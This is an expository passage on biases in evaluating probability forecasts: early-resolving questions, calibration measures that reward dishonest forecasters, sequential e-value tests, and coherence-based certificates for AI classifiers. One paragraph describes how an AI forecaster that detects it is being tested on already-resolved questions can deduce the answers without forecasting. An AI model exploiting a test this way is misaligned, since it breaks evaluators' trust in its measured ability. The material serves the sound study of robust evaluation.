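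Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, documents the effect on Metaculus, a forecasting website. By August 2024, the site had 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 yes-or-no questions with known answers. Only 35 of these, or 1.7%, were scheduled to end after that date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 11, 2026, which they had done years earlier. Including the 35 questions raised the observed frequency of Yes, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its published track record, but researchers who download the data have to make the correction themselves.

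Lehmann also simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each event at every time. The forecaster's probabilities looked too low at every date before the last scheduled end. Once all the scheduled dates had passed, the forecasts matched the frequencies almost exactly.

The US Geological Survey's 2008 earthquake forecasts for California, which gave probabilities for the next 30 years, raise the same difficulty on a longer scale. In 2019, earthquakes of magnitude up to 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the forecast chance of one above 6.7 was below 10%. Counting such cases makes the forecasts look too low, but the areas that have stayed quiet can't count as successes until 2038.

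Lehmann's remedy is to keep only questions whose scheduled end has passed, regardless of how or when they resolved. This can mean throwing away known answers or waiting for decades. It is better to ask forecasters in advance how the probability is spread over time. For the ten-year questions, the forecaster would have given about 3.5% for the first year, and after twelve months an observer could have compared this with the 35 events. Where forecasters gave only a total, an observer can assume a constant yearly risk. A 10% chance over 30 years then becomes about 4% over the 11 years to 2019.

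Splitting the data by how long each event took reintroduces the bias. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that the quick group would contain many events that happened sooner than forecasters honestly expected, and the slow group many that happened later. The study also had to exclude 35 Metaculus events.

Paleka and colleagues found the same selection in tests of AI forecasters. Researchers often test a model on past questions whose answers they already know. At least 3.8% of the questions in a data set by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early, as had at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues. A model that detects that it is taking such a test can work out these answers without forecasting. For example, if the question is whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 and the examiner already knows the answer, it must be Yes, because No could not be known until 2036.

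The bias can also be toward No. Suppose someone had asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved to No. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using a question only if the examiner could already have confirmed every possible answer.

### Measures that penalize honest forecasts

Even when a record has no missing or shared answers, it can make an honest forecaster look worse than a dishonest one. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) study a forecaster who knows the correct conditional probabilities and sees each outcome before making the next forecast. They ask whether stating those probabilities gives the best expected score.

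In their main example, outcomes come in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, then a 0, then a 1. The honest forecasts are 1/2, 0 and 1. A strategic forecaster also starts with 1/2, but then uses one of the two certain outcomes to cancel the error:

| Outcomes | Honest forecasts | Strategic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

In each block, the strategic forecaster says 1/2 twice and exactly one of the two outcomes is a 1, so its record is perfectly calibrated after every block. The honest forecaster's calibration depends on luck, so over 1,000 blocks the number of 1s that follow its forecasts of 1/2 typically differs from 500 by about 13. That difference becomes a negligible share of the record as it grows, but it is more than zero.

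The honest forecaster does better on squared error, with a total of 250 against 500 for the strategic forecaster, who pretends to be unsure about outcomes that are certain.

The gap can be much larger for expected calibration error, which treats every stated value separately. Suppose each coin has a slight bias, different from all the others. The honest forecaster then states 1,000 different probabilities near 1/2, each once. Each outcome differs from its stated probability by about 1/2, so the honest forecaster's total penalty is about 500. The strategic forecaster rounds all the probabilities to 1/2, uses the same trick, and still scores zero. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for this measure the honest forecaster's penalty can grow in proportion to the length T of the record while another strategy has no penalty.

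Measures with continuous weights, such as smooth calibration error, reduce the largest gap found between the honest forecaster's error and another strategy's to the order of √T. But the gap occurs on ordinary data. For any independent outcomes whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the honest forecaster's smooth calibration error is at least of order √T, while some other strategy keeps it to a power of log T. For a million fair coin tosses, the honest forecaster's error is about 400.

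Honest forecasting always minimizes a forecaster's expected squared error. But squared error doesn't measure calibration alone, because even the correct forecast of a fair coin has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. Haghtalab and colleagues wanted a measure that becomes negligible relative to the number of tosses T when forecasts of repeated coin tosses are correct, stays large when they are wrong, and gives forecasters little incentive to be dishonest.

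They solve this by computing the smooth calibration error on a random selection of days, each included with probability 1/2, and averaging over all selections. In the example with fair coins, this completely removes the strategic forecaster's advantage. An honest forecast of 1/2 contributes an error of +1/2 or −1/2 if the selection includes its day, so each block contributes 0 with probability 1/2, and +1/2 or −1/2 with probability 1/4 each. The strategic forecaster has one error of +1/2 and one of −1/2 in every block. These add up to 0 only if the selection includes both days or neither, so the probabilities of 0, +1/2 and −1/2 are the same as for the honest forecaster. Over 1,000 blocks, both forecasters have an expected score of about 9.

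Haghtalab and colleagues prove that honest forecasts come within a constant factor of the best possible expected score under this measure. They also show that a deterministic forecaster can keep the score to the order of √T against an adversary who chooses each outcome after seeing all earlier outcomes and forecasts. No forecaster can guarantee that rate for expected calibration error.

### Testing one forecast from each group

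If the groups that share an answer are known, a record can be tested using one forecast from each. On clusters, this discards nearly all the forecasts but is more informative. After ten blocks, the first sentence of each block gives ten independent outcomes if the digits behave like fair coins, whereas the full record has an effective sample size of 1.22. A test that rejects a steady 90% forecaster when six or fewer of the ten sentences are true would wrongly reject a correct 90% forecast 1.3% of the time. If the digits behave like fair coins, it would reject the 90% forecaster 83% of the time.

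As with weightings, the tester must choose the groups and the forecasts without hindsight, and the independence of the groups remains an assumption.

Ten groups are too few for finer distinctions. In the ten-election example, suppose a skeptic suspects that the correct probability is 50%, not 70%. The skeptic starts with one dollar and bets on one forecast from each group at fair odds for 70%, multiplying the capital by 5/7 after each true statement and by 5/3 after each false one. If 70% is right, the expected factor is 0.7 × 5/7 + 0.3 × 5/3 = 1, so the skeptic has no advantage. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 5%. The skeptic can therefore check the record after every group and reject 70% as soon as the capital reaches 20 dollars.

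If five of the ten statements are true, the skeptic has only 2.39 dollars. At that rate, the skeptic needs about 34 groups to reach 20 dollars. If the skeptic bet on all 1,000 forecasts as if they were independent, the skeptic would have 7 × 10³⁷ dollars from the same result, even though a correct 70% forecaster has a 15% chance of a record at least this bad.

Statisticians call each betting factor an e-value. It can't be negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis holds. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, use e-values to compare probability forecasts as the data arrive. If each answer comes before the next forecast, one can multiply the factors, as the skeptic does.

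Suppose a forecaster states every day the probability of rain ten days later. The skeptic has to place ten bets before the first one is settled and can't reinvest any winnings until then. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) defines e-values for this case, with a general lag of h days. As with learning algorithms under a fixed delay, the skeptic can split the record into h interleaved parts, multiply the factors within each part and average the h results. With a ten-day lag, the first part contains days 1, 11, 21 and so on, and the second contains days 2, 12, 22 and so on.

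This average is valid evidence on a date fixed in advance, but *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) explains that it is not automatically valid if the skeptic may stop at any time. One reason is that the skeptic could stop when a pending bet is almost certainly lost but has not yet reduced the capital. The paper converts the capital into a p-value and then back into a smaller e-value that stays valid whenever the skeptic stops. By one standard conversion, a capital of 10,000 dollars gives a p-value of 1/10,000, which gives an e-value of 50.

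These methods need a fixed lag between a forecast and its answer. On clusters, that lag keeps growing, so a tester has to choose forecasts that allow good feedback.

### Evidence from answers that contradict each other

We can detect some miscalibration before we know any answers. Suppose a predictor gives probabilities to statements and their negations, and each pair of probabilities adds up to 1.19 on average. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so the true frequencies add up to 1. The average errors for the statements and for their negations therefore add up to 0.19, so at least one of them is 9.5 percentage points or more.

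Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, turns this idea into a general test. The test gives a lower bound, called a certificate, on a predictor's average calibration error over a fixed set of logically related questions. The bound comes from de Finetti's Dutch book, in which a bettor places bets on several questions about the same case and counts only the profit guaranteed under every possible answer.

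How much the bettor can prove depends on what each bet may take into account. Kato's example has four equally likely pairs of answers:

| Answer to "A?" | Answer to "not A?" | Sum | Guaranteed profit if bets may depend on both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 5/4 | 1/4 |

The bettor buys both shares when the sum is below 1 and sells both when it is above 1. The average profit is 3/8, or 3/16 per question. But ordinary calibration compares each stated probability only with how often the statements given that probability are true, so a bet on "not A" can depend only on the answer to "not A". The bettor then can't both buy at 1/2 in the first case and sell at 1/2 in the second. Only the profits in the last two cases remain, an average of 1/16 per question.

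The first two cases by themselves are compatible with perfect calibration. If A is true exactly when the predictor says 1, then the answers 0 and 1 are always right, and "not A" is true half the times the predictor assigns it 1/2. Averaging how far the answers are from consistency would therefore give three times as much miscalibration as one can prove.

Small changes in the answers can make the exact bound jump. Suppose the predictor gives 0.499 in the first case and 0.501 in the second, and only these two cases occur. The bettor can now tell them apart from the answer to "not A" alone, and the bound rises from 0 to just above 1/4. Rounding the answers to two decimals returns the bound to 0. Kato therefore limits how quickly bets may change with the stated probability, much as logical induction requires traders to be continuous. With this limit, the bound changes smoothly, and it is positive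 whenever the exact bound is.

Kato applied the method to four AI systems that classify texts: Jev, a commercial decision model; Eikos, an open decision model; Qwen3.5, the general model that Eikos is based on; and DeBERTa, an older type of classifier. For each text, the systems chose among the categories and also judged separately whether the text did or did not belong to each one. This produced 12 probabilities per news story and 47 per encyclopedia entry, for which the systems also judged some combined categories. Kato ran a pilot with 200 texts, then fixed and registered the design before collecting the main data.

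| System | News: texts | News: certificate | Encyclopedia: texts | Encyclopedia: certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 10,000 | 0.029 | – | – |
| Eikos | 10,000 | 0.095 | 2,000 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5 | 10,000 | 0.185 | 5,000 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa | 10,000 | 0.070 | 10,000 | 0.032 |

Jev did not meet the pilot criterion on the encyclopedia entries, so Kato collected no main data for that pair. The other seven certificates were all positive, and each first became positive after between 170 and 1,580 texts. If the texts are independent draws from one source, the chance that any of the seven is too high is at most 5%. For example, the certificate for Qwen3.5 on the news questions gives a lower bound of 18.5 percentage points on its average calibration error.

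The correct categories were available, and Kato used them to estimate the errors directly. The certificates were between about half and nine tenths of these estimates. A simpler bettor, whose stakes ignored the stated probabilities, detected almost as much, so most of what the method detected was inconsistency in the average answers.

A certificate can't show which question has the wrong answers, because the error could always be in the others. A certificate of zero isn't evidence of good calibration either, because a predictor whose answers are always consistent with each other gets zero even if those answers have nothing to do with the truth.

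The same reasoning applies to clusters that don't involve digits of π. Suppose the forecaster who gives 90% to every sentence also gives 90% to its negation. With equal weights, the bias on the sentences and the bias on the negations can each return to zero infinitely often. But the two biases always add up to 0.8, so on any given day at least one is 0.4 or more.
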